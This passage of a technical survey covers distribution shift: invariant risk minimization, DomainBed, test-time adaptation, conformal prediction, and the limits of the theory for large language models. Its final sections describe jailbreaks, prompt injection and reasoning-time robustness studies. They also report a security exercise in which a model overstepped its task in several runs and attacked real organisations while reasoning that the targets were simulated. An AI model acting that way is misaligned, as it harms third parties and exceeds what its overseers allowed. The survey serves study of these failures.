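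Training on varied environments is more likely to protect against a new one if the environments vary in a simple way. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) consider environments described by a few parameters, such as how often the colour matches the label. If there are finitely many possible inputs and their probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters (a strong form of smoothness), almost any two environments are enough to identify every invariant rule. Continuity alone is not enough, since the distributions could then change in a new way outside the range seen in training.

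### When the practical objective fails

The IRM condition is too hard to enforce exactly in a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies all the network's scores by a factor w and penalizes any environment in which changing w from 1 would reduce the loss:

total loss + λ × the sum over environments of (slope of the loss at w = 1)².

This condition is weaker than true invariance, and Kamath and colleagues show what can slip through. In their version of the digits, the digit matches the label 90% of the time, and the colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. The label is +1 or −1, and so are the values of the digit and the colour. Let the score have the sign of the digit, with size a if the colour agrees with it and size b if not. If β is the share of images whose colour does not match the label, the penalty for squared loss is zero when

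a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

The invariant rule, a = b = 0.8, satisfies this for every β. The rule a = 0.956, b = 0.294 also satisfies it, although it depends heavily on colour. In the training environments, its scores are slightly too high when digit and colour agree and too low when they don't, and the two errors cancel in the penalty. Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so a rule that satisfies it in two environments satisfies it in all of them, and adding more environments cannot rule out the colour-dependent rule.

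The exact form of the practical condition selects this solution because its training loss is lower than the invariant rule's. The table gives each rule's average loss (half the squared error).

| Rule | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 75% | Colour matches 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant rule | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

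All three rules predict the same labels and differ only in their confidence, so the failure does not reduce accuracy here. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on this version of the digits, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. When the network processed digit and colour separately, as the theory assumes, IRMv1 did worse.

With small samples, there may also be no useful rule that is exactly invariant, for example when the digit matches the label in 75.5% of one sample and 74.5% of another. A strict penalty then leaves only the rule that always gives a score of zero. A weaker penalty avoids this but allows some dependence on colour.

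*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a fix that reverses the condition. It holds constant the average score for a given label, rather than the average label for given features. In the example that average score is a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1), which changes with β unless a = b, so the bad solution fails the new condition. On one version of the coloured digits, the paper reports a test loss of 0.29 for the new method, 0.47 for the better of two versions of IRMv1 and 0.73 for ERM. A network that could not use the colour had a loss of 0.24. But the new condition can also reject the right features if the mix of digits within each label changes between environments, as Arjovsky and colleagues note for similar methods.

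### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether such methods help on a range of image tasks. Its testbed, DomainBed, contains seven datasets, each divided into several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one. To compare nine methods fairly, they tried the same number of random settings for each. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

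The table shows six of the nine. DANN, the domain-adversarial network, is used here to match features across the training domains. CORAL and MMD match feature distributions using simpler statistics.

| Method | Average accuracy, settings chosen on training domains (%) | Average accuracy, settings chosen on the hidden domain (%) | Coloured digits, settings chosen on training domains (%) | Coloured digits, settings chosen on the hidden domain (%) |
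|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 58.3 |

No method beat empirical risk minimization (ERM) by more than one point on average. ERM also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, more data augmentation and careful tuning. They do not claim that other methods can never help.

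IRM's advantage on the coloured digits disappears when the developer has to choose the settings without test labels. A network that uses colour is more accurate on held-out images from the training environments, so the developer will discard the invariant network. Kamath and colleagues point out that the original IRM experiment avoided this problem by using test accuracy to choose IRM's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its settings.

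Arjovsky and colleagues had partly anticipated ERM's strength. They expected it to do well when people label images by looking at them, because the image then determines the label in much the same way everywhere. They thought invariance could help more when the input is an effect of the label, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. Most of DomainBed's datasets contain images that people labelled by looking at them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt whether some of their tasks are fair, since a model trained only on photographs may not have enough information to recognise cartoons.

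DomainBed compares training objectives on the same data, so its results do not show that varied data is useless. CLIP's robustness came mainly from its diverse web images, not from a special training objective.

Later work has tried to remove the need for labelled environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes one such method, ZIN, which learns how to divide the data into environments while learning the features. It needs auxiliary information about each example, such as the time or place of collection, because pooled data alone would not be enough. In the original coloured digits, the colour matches 85% of the pooled labels and the digit 75%, but we can't tell from these figures which of the two match rates varies between environments.

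### Shifts that come from known transformations

A developer may know how inputs can change even without data from several environments. A camera may hang at an angle, for example, or part of its lens may be dirty. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, describe such shifts by a set 𝒯 of transformations. Each T in the set turns an input x into T(x) and leaves its label unchanged. The learner wants a rule with a low error under the worst transformation:

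minimize over h the maximum over T in 𝒯 of the probability that h(T(x)) ≠ y.

Here the adversary chooses one transformation for all inputs, whereas with a perturbation set it can choose a different change for each input. If a rule errs on one tenth of inputs under one transformation and on a different tenth under another, its worst-case error is 10% in this model, but its robust risk is 20%.

The simplest learner applies every transformation to every training example and picks the rule in the class H with the lowest worst-case error. It comes within ε of the best rule in H, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least a constant times

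(d′ + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where d′ is the VC dimension of the class of all rules that first apply some T and then some h.

For some classes, d′ is far larger than VC(H), the VC dimension of H, and every learner that returns a rule from H then needs a number of examples proportional to d′. But linear transformations, such as rotating an image or masking part of it, can require no extra examples. Suppose H contains every rule that multiplies the input by a matrix W of a given size and then applies some function from a fixed collection, as many neural networks do. Applying T first replaces W with WT, another matrix of the same size. The combined rule is already in H, so d′ is no larger than VC(H). For any finite 𝒯, d′ is at most of order VC(H) + log |𝒯|.

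The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of k because the learner knows the k transformations and can use them to turn each example into k. If the k distributions were unrelated, it would need separate examples from each, and the total would grow in proportion to k.

If some rule in H is perfect under every transformation, the learner can use ordinary data augmentation, adding all the transformed examples to the training set and running ERM once. If no rule is perfect, ERM on the enlarged set minimizes the average error over transformations, which can be low even when the error under one of them is high. Montasser and colleagues instead run ERM repeatedly, giving more weight after each round to the transformations with the most errors. The final predictor answers each input with one of the resulting rules, picked at random. For 360 rotations and ε = 0.1, the number of rounds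 in their theorem is about 4,700.

The set 𝒯 must contain the real shift. Almost any covariate shift between continuous distributions is a transformation of some kind, so a rich enough 𝒯 would cover nearly everything. But d′ may then be huge, and a single transformation that no rule handles well can keep the worst-case objective from distinguishing good rules from bad ones. Suppose one rule errs on 1%, 1% and 49% of inputs under three transformations, another errs on 49% under all three, and no rule errs on less than 49% under the third. The objective rates the two rules as equally good because their worst-case error is the same.

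Montasser and colleagues propose two alternative objectives, and the first rule does better on both. One maximizes the number of transformations under which the error is low. The other minimizes the largest gap between a rule's error under a transformation and the lowest error that any rule in H achieves under it. Neither objective makes the first rule reliable under the third transformation, because every rule in H errs on at least 49% of inputs there.

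## Can a deployed model adjust to the shift it meets?

A deployed model can sometimes adjust to the shift it meets. On a standard set of corrupted images, updates that use only unlabelled test inputs cut a network's error rate from 41% to 14%. But no such update works for every shift, and some make an accurate model worse. If the true label arrives after each prediction, a learner can meet a more modest goal under any shift by outputting sets of labels that contain the right one at a guaranteed average rate.

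### Re-estimating normalization statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which normalize each channel (one of the features computed by the previous layer) by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. They then multiply the result by a learned scale and add a learned offset. The mean and standard deviation normally come from the training data, so images taken in fog or with a new scanner can produce normalized values far outside their usual range. The simplest remedy is to use the mean and standard deviation of the current test batch instead.

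A tiny model with one channel answers 1 when the normalized value is positive and 0 otherwise. In training, the channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 1. After a shift, four test inputs have the values 4, 5, 7 and 8. Normalizing them with the training statistics gives 2, 3, 5 and 6, so the model labels all of them 1. Normalizing them with the batch's own mean of 6 and standard deviation of 1.58 gives −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26, so the model labels two inputs 0 and two inputs 1. This is an improvement if the shift moved all the values in the same way and the batch contains both labels in the usual proportions.

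### A single Tent update

In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) add a second step that makes the model more confident. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one label has probability 1 and highest when all labels are equally likely. They found that lower-entropy predictions on corrupted images were more often right.

Tent changes only the scales and offsets, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Suppose the tiny model gives label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the scale times the normalized value plus the offset. The scale starts at 1 and the offset at 0. One update on the four test inputs goes as follows:

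1. Normalize the batch with its own statistics, as above.
2. Calculate the probabilities of label 1, which are 22%, 35%, 65% and 78%. The model's answers for this batch are therefore 0, 0, 1 and 1.
3. Calculate the average entropy, which is 0.59.
4. Find how the entropy would change with each parameter. Its slope is −0.18 for the scale and 0 for the offset, because the batch is symmetric.
5. Move each parameter against its slope. With a step size of 1, the scale rises to 1.18 and the offset stays at 0.
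6. Use the new values for the next batch. If the same inputs came again, the probabilities would be 18%, 32%, 68% and 82%, and the entropy 0.55.

Here the update changes only the model's confidence. In a network with many channels, it also changes how much each feature counts, which can change the predicted labels.

### Side tasks and single inputs

Test-time training requires a model that was trained on two tasks before deployment. As *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2025) describes, a shared encoder turns each input into features, which one output layer uses for the main task and another uses for a side task that needs no human labels. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses. In the original version, the side task was to tell how far an image had been rotated. At test time, the model rotates the new image, updates the encoder to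 reduce the side-task loss on it, and then classifies the image with the main output layer.

*Adaptation Based Approaches to Distribution Shift Problems* (Zhang, 2021) describes MEMO, a method that works on a single input and needs no special training. MEMO makes several altered copies of the input, averages the model's predicted probabilities over them, and updates the weights to lower the entropy of that average. The updated model then classifies the original input. Because MEMO averages the predictions before computing entropy, the update penalizes disagreement between copies as well as uncertainty. If the model is 99% sure that one copy shows a cat and 99% sure that another shows a dog, each prediction has an entropy of 0.06, but their average has an entropy of 0.69.

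According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, test-time training and MEMO commonly restore the original weights after each input. This prevents a bad update from affecting later inputs, but it discards anything useful the model learned from that input. Gradient-based updates also take a lot of memory. For one standard vision model, the survey reports that Tent uses 5,165 MB, compared with 832 MB for ordinary prediction.

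### How much accuracy adaptation recovers

Wang and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to smaller images, at the highest severity.

| Method | Changes training? | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Error on CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | No | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| Test-time training | Yes | 17.5 | 45.0 |
| Re-estimated statistics | No | 17.3 | 42.6 |
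| Tent | No | 14.3 | 37.3 |

Most of Tent's gain on CIFAR-10-C, 23.5 of 26.5 points, comes from re-estimating the statistics. On ImageNet-C, Tent's error averaged 44.0% over all severities, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the statistics alone.

Tent remains a common baseline. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, found that it improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in each of three benchmarks, by an average of 23 points on CIFAR-10-C, 14 on CIFAR-100-C and 15 on ImageNet-C. Newer methods mostly aim at harder conditions. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, adapt several copies of the normalization parameters in different ways and combine their predictions. They report gains of 3–4% over the best earlier methods when corruptions are mixed, 2–3% when inputs arrive one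 at a time, and 1–2.5% when label frequencies change. For vision-language models such as CLIP, *CAMA* (2026) reports better results than earlier methods on all but one combination of model and benchmark.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found that gains from adaptation on CIFAR-10-C grew sharply with the severity of the corruption. Under a few mild corruptions, every adaptation method it tested did worse than the unadapted model, and Tent did worst.

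### Why updates go wrong

Low entropy doesn't require correct answers. A model that gives every input the same label with complete confidence has zero entropy, and an update can push a model that was fully accurate into that state. Suppose 60% of test inputs have score z = 1 and label 1, and 40% have score −1 and label 0, so the model is always right, and suppose the update can only add a constant to every score.

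| Constant added | Average entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 60–100% (the smaller group is at the boundary) |
| 3 | 0.20 | 60% |

The entropy falls throughout, because confidence rises more in the larger group than it falls in the smaller one. Once the smaller group crosses the boundary, further updates make the model more confident in its errors. *CAMA* describes the same process in real networks, where corruption makes the features of different images more alike. This biases the predictions towards some classes, and entropy minimization amplifies the bias until the predictions collapse.

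A model's predictions are a poor basis for updating it when most of them are wrong at the start. When Wang and colleagues moved a network from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error was 71.3% without adaptation and 79.8% with Tent.

Even without a collapse, entropy may not determine which model the update produces. Shamsi and colleagues ran one adaptation method five times on blurred images, changing only the random seed. The final entropies ranged from 0.241 to 0.249, but the accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found the same underspecification in ordinary training, but here the developer has no test labels to pick the best run.

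Batch statistics cause separate problems when a batch is unbalanced or small. Suppose a channel is near 0 for healthy lungs and near 2 for sick ones, and the model answers "sick" above the batch mean. A balanced batch has a mean of about 1, which separates the two groups. If everyone in the batch is sick, the mean is about 2, and the model calls roughly half of them healthy. Small batches add random error. With 64 independent values, the estimated mean is typically off by an eighth of a standard deviation, and with four values by half of one. Some newer networks normalize each input separately, which avoids these problems, but their entropy updates can still fail.

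*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) explains that the usual remedy for misleading predictions is to leave unreliable inputs out of the update. Other methods limit how far important weights can move or periodically restore some of them. *CAMA* adds a term that discourages the model from giving every input the same label, though making this term too strong hinders adaptation.

Adaptation also exposes a deployed model to attacks much like data poisoning, even if its original training data were clean. An ordinary deployed classifier answers each user independently of what others submit. But if a shared model updates on batches from many users, malicious inputs can corrupt the update and change the answers other people receive, as *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) shows.

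### When adaptation can work

The impossibility results for domain adaptation apply here, since a deployed model with unlabelled inputs has no more information than a learner that also keeps its training data. Any guarantee needs an assumption that connects the unlabelled inputs to the correct labels. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) describes a common assumption in learning from unlabelled data, that each input has one clear label and so the model should rarely be uncertain.

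A more direct assumption concerns the update itself. Let ℓ be the loss on the real task and ψ the proxy loss that the update reduces, such as entropy. A small step of size η against the gradient of ψ changes the task loss by about

−η (∇ψ · ∇ℓ).

The step therefore helps if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, meaning that their inner product is positive. The original paper on test-time training proved a version of this result for side tasks.

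Zhou and colleagues use it to work out how long recovery from a shift takes. They make four main assumptions:

- The gradients are aligned: ∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ a‖∇ℓ‖² − b, where a is positive and b allows for a systematic error in the proxy.
- Near the original weights, both losses are smooth and the proxy loss has a single minimum. The updates never leave this region.
- The test distribution changes by a limited amount at each step, so a series of stable periods approximates the whole stream.
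- The dependence between inputs fades exponentially with the time between them.

Their benchmark is the nearby model with the lowest proxy loss. The recovery complexity is the number of batches after a shift until, at every later step, the task loss exceeds the benchmark's by more than ε with probability at most δ. For fixed δ and small enough b, simple gradient updates achieve a recovery complexity of order

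C/(B·a²·ε),

up to a logarithmic factor, where B is the batch size and C measures correlation over time. If the proxy is perfectly aligned (b = 0), no method that relies on noisy gradients of the proxy loss can do better than this order in the worst case. Doubling the alignment a makes recovery about four times as fast. In a one-dimensional simulation, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the recovery time from 77 batches to 19.

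Correlated inputs carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Dividing the batch size by a factor C gives the equivalent number of independent inputs. C is 1 when the inputs are independent, and 5 when the dependence between inputs i steps apart is at most (1/4)^i. In the second case, a batch of 64 is worth about 13 independent inputs.

If a stream of T batches contains K shifts and the model takes τ batches to recover from each, its loss exceeds the target on average in at most a fraction δ + (K + 1)τ/T of the batches. With δ = 5%, τ = 50 and T = 10,000, this bound is 10% for nine shifts and 55% for 99. A model that needs 50 batches to recover gains little from adapting if the next shift usually comes after 60.

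The guarantee is relative to a nearby model, which may itself be inaccurate. Developers also cannot check the alignment during deployment, because computing the gradient of the task loss requires labels. Zhou and colleagues measured the alignment for Tent on ImageNet-C, which has labels, while varying how strongly successive images were correlated.

| Correlation over time | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy (points) | Corruptions with a gain |
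|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | +14.7 | 15 of 15 |
| Weak | 0.157 | +13.7 | 15 of 15 |
| Moderate | 0.090 | +3.6 | 12 of 15 |
| Strong | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 of 15 |

The alignment has the same sign as the average gain here, but its size poorly predicts how large the gain is across datasets. The alignment was 0.066 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.705 on CIFAR-100-C, yet Tent gained more on CIFAR-10-C.

### Conformal prediction

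Conformal prediction leaves the model as it is and changes the form of the answer. It outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the miss rate the user accepts. For α = 10% and 99 labelled examples held out from training, it works as follows:

1. Score each held-out example by how badly its true label fits the model's prediction, for instance 1 minus the predicted probability of that label.
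2. Take the 90th smallest score as the threshold.
3. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label with a predicted probability of at least 30%. For a scan to which the model assigns probabilities of 55% for normal, 35% for bacterial pneumonia and 10% for COVID-19, the set is "normal or bacterial pneumonia".

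The proof requires only that the new example come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The proof holds however bad the model is, though a very bad model will produce large sets.

This argument fails under a shift. Suppose the threshold misses the true label for 5% of one group and 55% of another. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of the training distribution P, the overall miss rate is 10%, which matches the guarantee. If they make up 30% and 70% of the test distribution Q, the overall miss rate is 40%.

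### Weighting for covariate shift

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each held-out score in proportion to the density ratio at its input. The new input also gets a weight, and its score is set to infinity. The threshold is the point below which a share 1 − α of the total weight lies. In the two-group example, the weights are 1/3 and 7, and the threshold rises until the miss rate on Q is 10%, for instance with 3% in the first group and 13% in the second.

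Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on NASA measurements of noise from aircraft wings, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases without a shift and 82.2% under an artificial covariate shift. The weighted version, using the true weights, covered 90.8% under the shift, but its coverage varied more between trials because weighting reduces the effective sample size.

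Too few held-out examples can make the sets useless. With 50 examples in the usual 90/10 proportions, the weights add up to 50, and a new input from the second group adds 7. The infinite score has 7/57, or 12%, of the total weight, which is more than α, so the set must include every label.

Developers usually have to estimate the weights, so the guarantee is only approximate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a similar correction for label shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that if inputs and labels can shift together in any way, no method can guarantee coverage for every class and keep its prediction sets small enough to be useful without some test labels.

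### Adjusting with feedback

When the true label arrives after each prediction, the learner can correct its miss rate directly. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, build the set at step t with a working miss rate αₜ in place of α, then update it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

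The long-run guarantee makes no assumption about the data:

1. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up the updates over T steps gives αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ × (αT − number of misses), with t = T on the left.
3. The left side can't be larger in size than max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ. Dividing by γT shows that the average miss rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

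With α = α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and 10,000 steps, the limit is 0.905/50, or about 0.018. The average miss rate is therefore between 8.2% and 11.8%, even if an adversary picks every input and label.

Gibbs and Candès used the method to predict the volatility of share prices. With a fixed miss rate, coverage fell far below 90% for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rate, two-year averages of coverage stayed as close to 90% as they would if each prediction missed independently with probability 10%. A hospital might find the method harder to use, since a confirmed diagnosis can take weeks.

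### What the average leaves open

A learner could meet a long-run target of 90% coverage without looking at the inputs, by outputting every label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. None of these sets would give the user any information about the correct label.

Misses can also cluster in time. With the settings above, 1,800 easy cases in a row would raise αₜ from 0.1 to 1. The method could then miss the next 223 cases before its sets include every label. The miss rate over all 2,023 cases would be only 11%.

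Controlling the average too tightly can make individual steps less reliable. If each set missed independently with probability 10%, the number of misses in a million steps would typically differ from 100,000 by about 300. The bound above limits the difference to 181, so the method must sometimes make sets too large or too small to compensate for past luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that a learner can keep the average within about 1/√T of the target on every sequence and, if the data don't shift, still match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction at each step, up to a constant factor. Any faster rate reduces that accuracy in the worst case. Their algorithm uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the long-run limit requires.

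The same averaging hides differences between groups. In the two-group example, coverage on the training distribution P is exactly 90%, but it is 95% in the larger group and 45% in the smaller one. A patient in the smaller group who reads "90% coverage" would be badly misled. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that standard conformal prediction on medical data also met its overall target but covered several clinically important groups less often.

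If the groups are known and each has enough labelled examples, a developer can calibrate each group separately. However, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee the promised coverage for each individual input under all distributions without further assumptions. Methods that aim at finer groups often produce much larger prediction sets.

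## How far does the theory reach to large language models?

The theorems do not yet give a useful guarantee for large language models, which are networks trained first to continue text and then to follow instructions. The theorems' positive results depend on assumptions that fail for these models or that nobody can check. The danger is the same as for classifiers, since prompts change after training and some users design them to cause errors. Models also increasingly work as agents that run code or browse the web, so their actions affect the inputs they receive next.

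### Which assumptions fail

Most of the guarantees assume that the correct rule belongs to a known concept class of modest VC dimension. A network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, and large language models have billions. If the VC dimension were 10 billion, Rejectron's theorem would require about 270 trillion labelled examples and as many unlabelled test inputs to limit errors to 20% of Q and rejections to 10% of P. No one can check the assumption that some setting of the weights gives the right response to every prompt, either.

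Many settings of the weights fit the training data but behave differently elsewhere. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that the model's behaviour on new inputs then depends on its inductive biases, the preferences among rules that fit the data. These biases come from the architecture, the optimiser and other design choices. No current theory predicts them well enough to replace a small concept class.

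The theorems also assume one correct label per input, but a request for a summary has many good answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI report in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that human evaluators often struggled to agree even on whether a response was harmful. For example, a response to a request for help with plagiarism might contain only general information. If such cases mean that even the best rule errs on 5% of both P and Q, no PQ learner can guarantee that its errors and rejections total less than about 8%.

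The labelling rule isn't fixed either. The answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election, and a company can change which responses are acceptable by rewriting its content policy. Both are concept shifts, which unlabelled prompts do not reveal. The right response may also depend on facts missing from the prompt, such as whether a question about locks comes from a locksmith or a burglar.

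PQ and TDS learners need a batch of test inputs before they answer, while a chatbot has to reply to each message as it arrives. An agent's inputs also aren't independent draws from a fixed Q, because they depend on its earlier actions.

None of this exempts language models from the impossibility results, since taking away a helpful assumption cannot make a learning problem easier.

### Hostile prompts as test-time attacks

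A hostile prompt is a test-time attack because it uses an input to make the model err and leaves the trained model unchanged. The model may give help that the safety rules forbid, or it may obey instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or document, which is called prompt injection. A user who attacks a chatbot can write any text, so the attacker has almost free choice of input. In prompt injection, the attacker controls only part of the input.

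Adversarial training requires a perturbation set, but Zaremba and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance every way to reword a prompt without changing the correct response. Developers therefore train against known attacks while attackers look for new ones.

Attacks on large language models now take more effort. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they examined, but that the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a factor of about 40. The extra time does not in itself lower robust risk, which is the share of inputs on which any successful attack exists. A model with a universal jailbreak still has a robust risk near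 100% on forbidden requests.

### Does more reasoning time help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can vary how much computation the models use on these steps. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether more reasoning made two OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. They did not train the models against the attacks.

Most of their tasks had one clearly correct answer. In one group of tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled and used to try to make it answer 42, for instance. Longer hostile passages succeeded more often, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In some cases it rose first, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

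More reasoning also stopped most prompt injections in a web-browsing task. It improved accuracy on both altered and unaltered photographs, whereas adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered ones.

Forty people then tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They collected 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, and the researchers retried each prompt at the other four.

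A successful attack took an average of 11 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Of the 80 prompts found at other levels, 36% also worked at the lowest level, 30% at the next and about 20% at each of the top three.

The highest level made attacks about twice as hard as the lowest, which would not stop a patient attacker. If attempts succeed independently, the chance of success per attempt fell from about 9% to 4%. Someone who makes 100 attempts at the highest level would still have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

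Extra reasoning did not clearly help when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker that could rephrase forbidden requests usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. In a separate test, rewording the requests raised one attack's success rate from under 5% to as much as 25%. Some of the reworded requests no longer showed any harmful intent, so answering them may not have broken the model's rules. Without an agreed label for each request, it is hard to tell a robustness failure from a grading mistake.

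Even in clear cases, a model needs more than reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues list other requirements, including a specification of what is allowed and the ability to separate instructions from data. Someone has to write the rules in that specification before more reasoning can help the model apply them to an unfamiliar prompt.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also benefit from more reasoning. But if the intermediate steps are accessible, more reasoning consistently makes the models less robust. One possible reason is that a longer chain has more steps where something can go wrong. If each step has an independent 1% chance of revealing forbidden information, a chain of ten steps has about a 10% chance of revealing some, and a chain of 100 steps has about a 63% chance.

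*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust. It proposes that the benefit depends on how closely the components of an attacked input resemble the training data. If so, a little more training on attacked inputs can make reasoning more effective, but reasoning cannot replace training data that cover the test distribution.

### When a model acts instead of answering

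A model that answers questions correctly may still do the wrong thing as an agent. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

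Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often argued, invalidly, that the targets were simulated. Models from other providers behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

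This resembles covariate shift, because the harm is the same whether the model is given the situation as a question or a task. A safety test made up only of questions would have missed the failure. However, the 21% does not measure accuracy lost to a shift, since there is no matching failure rate for the same situations posed as questions. The figure also comes from a model without its usual safeguards.

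### "I don't know" and formal abstention

A language model that outputs "I don't know" abstains much as a selective classifier does. Refusing a forbidden request is different, because the refusal is itself the correct response.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on a set of factual questions that they must answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines the "hallucination rate" as how often a model guesses wrong when it does not know the answer. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test by removing questions that were public or had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting others. The rates below are for the updated test and come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

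| Model | Month | Hallucination rate (%) | Correct, share of all questions (%) | Wrong, share of all questions (%) | Wrong, share of answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4 | 48 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11 | 58 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50 | 65 | 17 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55 | – | – | – |
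| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59 | – | – | – |

The last two columns follow from the hallucination rate and the share of correct answers, if every response that is neither correct nor wrong counts as declining. The figures for Opus 5.5 also depend on the assumption that its overall score of 48 is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a formula that fits both Gemini models.

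A model can know a great deal and still guess often. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest hallucination rate of the six, but Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models for factual accuracy. Whether guessing is better than declining depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of α, as in min-max abstention. With α = 0.1, the average loss is 0.07 for Argon, 0.08 for Carbon and 0.19 for Opus 5.5. With α = 0.5, Carbon has the lowest loss at 0.23, followed by Opus 5.5 at 0.26 and Argon at 0.27.

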